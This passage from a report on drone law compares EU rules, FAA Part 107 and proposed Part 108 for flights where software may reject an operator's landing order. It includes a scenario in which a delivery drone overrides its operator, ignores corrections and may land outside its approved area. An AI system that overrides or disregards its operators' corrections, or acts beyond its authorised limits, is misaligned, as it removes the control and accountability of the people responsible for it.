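The drone must also stay within sight. The FAA can waive that requirement, but the list of rules it can waive does not include the pilot's duty to be able to direct the aircraft. A waiver therefore lets the drone fly farther away, where the link is likely to be slower, but the pilot must still be able to direct it. Like the EU definition, Part 107 gives no maximum delay.

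In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in Part 107 as far as the emergency requires. This permission applies to the pilot, and the rule does not address deviations chosen by the software alone. If the pilot set up the software knowing that it might deviate, a lawyer could argue that the choice was the pilot's. The argument is weaker if the pilot tried to stop the landing and the software overrode the command.

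### Part 108 is still not final

Part 108 would set separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that these rules would exist alongside Part 107 and that qualified companies would no longer have to apply for case-by-case waivers.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was not final at the beginning of December 2026. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and a 2024 law gives it 16 months from then to issue the final version. The deadline is therefore 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final text had been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July. Its substance was not yet public when the FAA submitted it, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*.

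Under the proposal, people would direct highly automated aircraft through simplified controls instead of steering them. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all of the company's flights, while flight coordinators would monitor the flights and could intervene. A coordinator might be able to order a drone to land without being able to steer it down, which would suit a slow communication link.

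According to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*, the company would need approval for its operating area before flying there, and would have to follow the manufacturer's instructions and normally stay below 400 feet. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* calls the proposed regulations "performance-based", meaning that they set the result a company must achieve more than the equipment it must use. Such rules could permit landing-site software without mentioning it.

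The final rule may differ from the proposal. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that what had been made public was "very much what's coming". He also said the department had taken extra time to avoid locking companies into particular technologies. His remarks are a fair guide to the rule's general direction, but a company planning a contingency landing needs the exact wording. For now, no clause of Part 108 requires the company's drone to accept an operator's correction or excuses it from doing so.

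### A delivery drone lands somewhere else

Suppose the drone near the school belongs to a delivery company and is flying beyond its operator's sight. As before, the software rejects the late order to land on the sports field, and this time it lands the drone in the car park before the operator's objection can reach it.

In the EU, this flight belongs in the specific category, or in the certified category if the authority considers the risk too high. The company should have described the refusal and the places where the drone may land in its risk assessment. The landing complies with the authorisation if the car park is inside the approved volume and the emergency procedure allows the software to choose it. If the car park is outside that volume, the company has to explain a containment failure, even if nobody was hurt and the car park was the safest place available.

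Whether the flight was autonomous depends on whether the operator could have intervened. If the drone would have accepted a correction that arrived in time, the company can argue that the operator was able to intervene and that the flight was automatic rather than autonomous. That argument is weak if the delay is so long that corrections almost never arrive in time. If the software ignores corrections, the company should have planned an autonomous operation and allocated the pilot's tasks.

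The company holds the authorisation, so it is responsible to the authority for the design of the operation. It must report safety-related occurrences and keep records of unusual ones for at least three years. The operator is responsible for the pilot's duties, such as following the company's procedures. If the drone injured somebody in the car park, largely national law would determine who pays. The regulation requires the company to confirm that it complies with the applicable rules on liability and insurance.

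In the United States, a company using Part 107 would need a waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA would first ask the remote pilot in command about the landing, even though the pilot had ordered the drone to go somewhere else. The pilot could answer that the refusal was a known safety function that protected the people on the field, but would also have to explain how they were able to direct an aircraft that had just rejected their choice of site. Many American delivery companies instead fly under air-carrier certificates with exemptions, and the case would then depend largely on the conditions of those approvals.

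| Rules | What needs approval first | Who answers to the regulator | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU specific category | The operation, based on its risk assessment and safety measures | The company, and the operator for the pilot's duties | How much delay still leaves the operator "able to intervene" |
| US Part 107 | Flight beyond sight, through a waiver | The remote pilot in command | Whether the pilot's emergency powers cover a choice made by software |
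| US Part 108, as proposed | The operating area and the company's permit or certificate | Mainly the company, through its operations supervisor | The final wording |

An EU company can settle many of these points in its own application. It can list the hazards that justify a refusal, name the reserve sites, and state the longest delay at which it still considers the operator able to intervene. A narrow refusal rule makes this much easier.

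The approval would cover only what the company described. The company must apply for an updated authorisation if it makes a significant change to the operation or to the safety measures listed in its authorisation. A software update that let the drone refuse landings for new reasons, or choose sites on unsurveyed ground, would probably count as a significant change.
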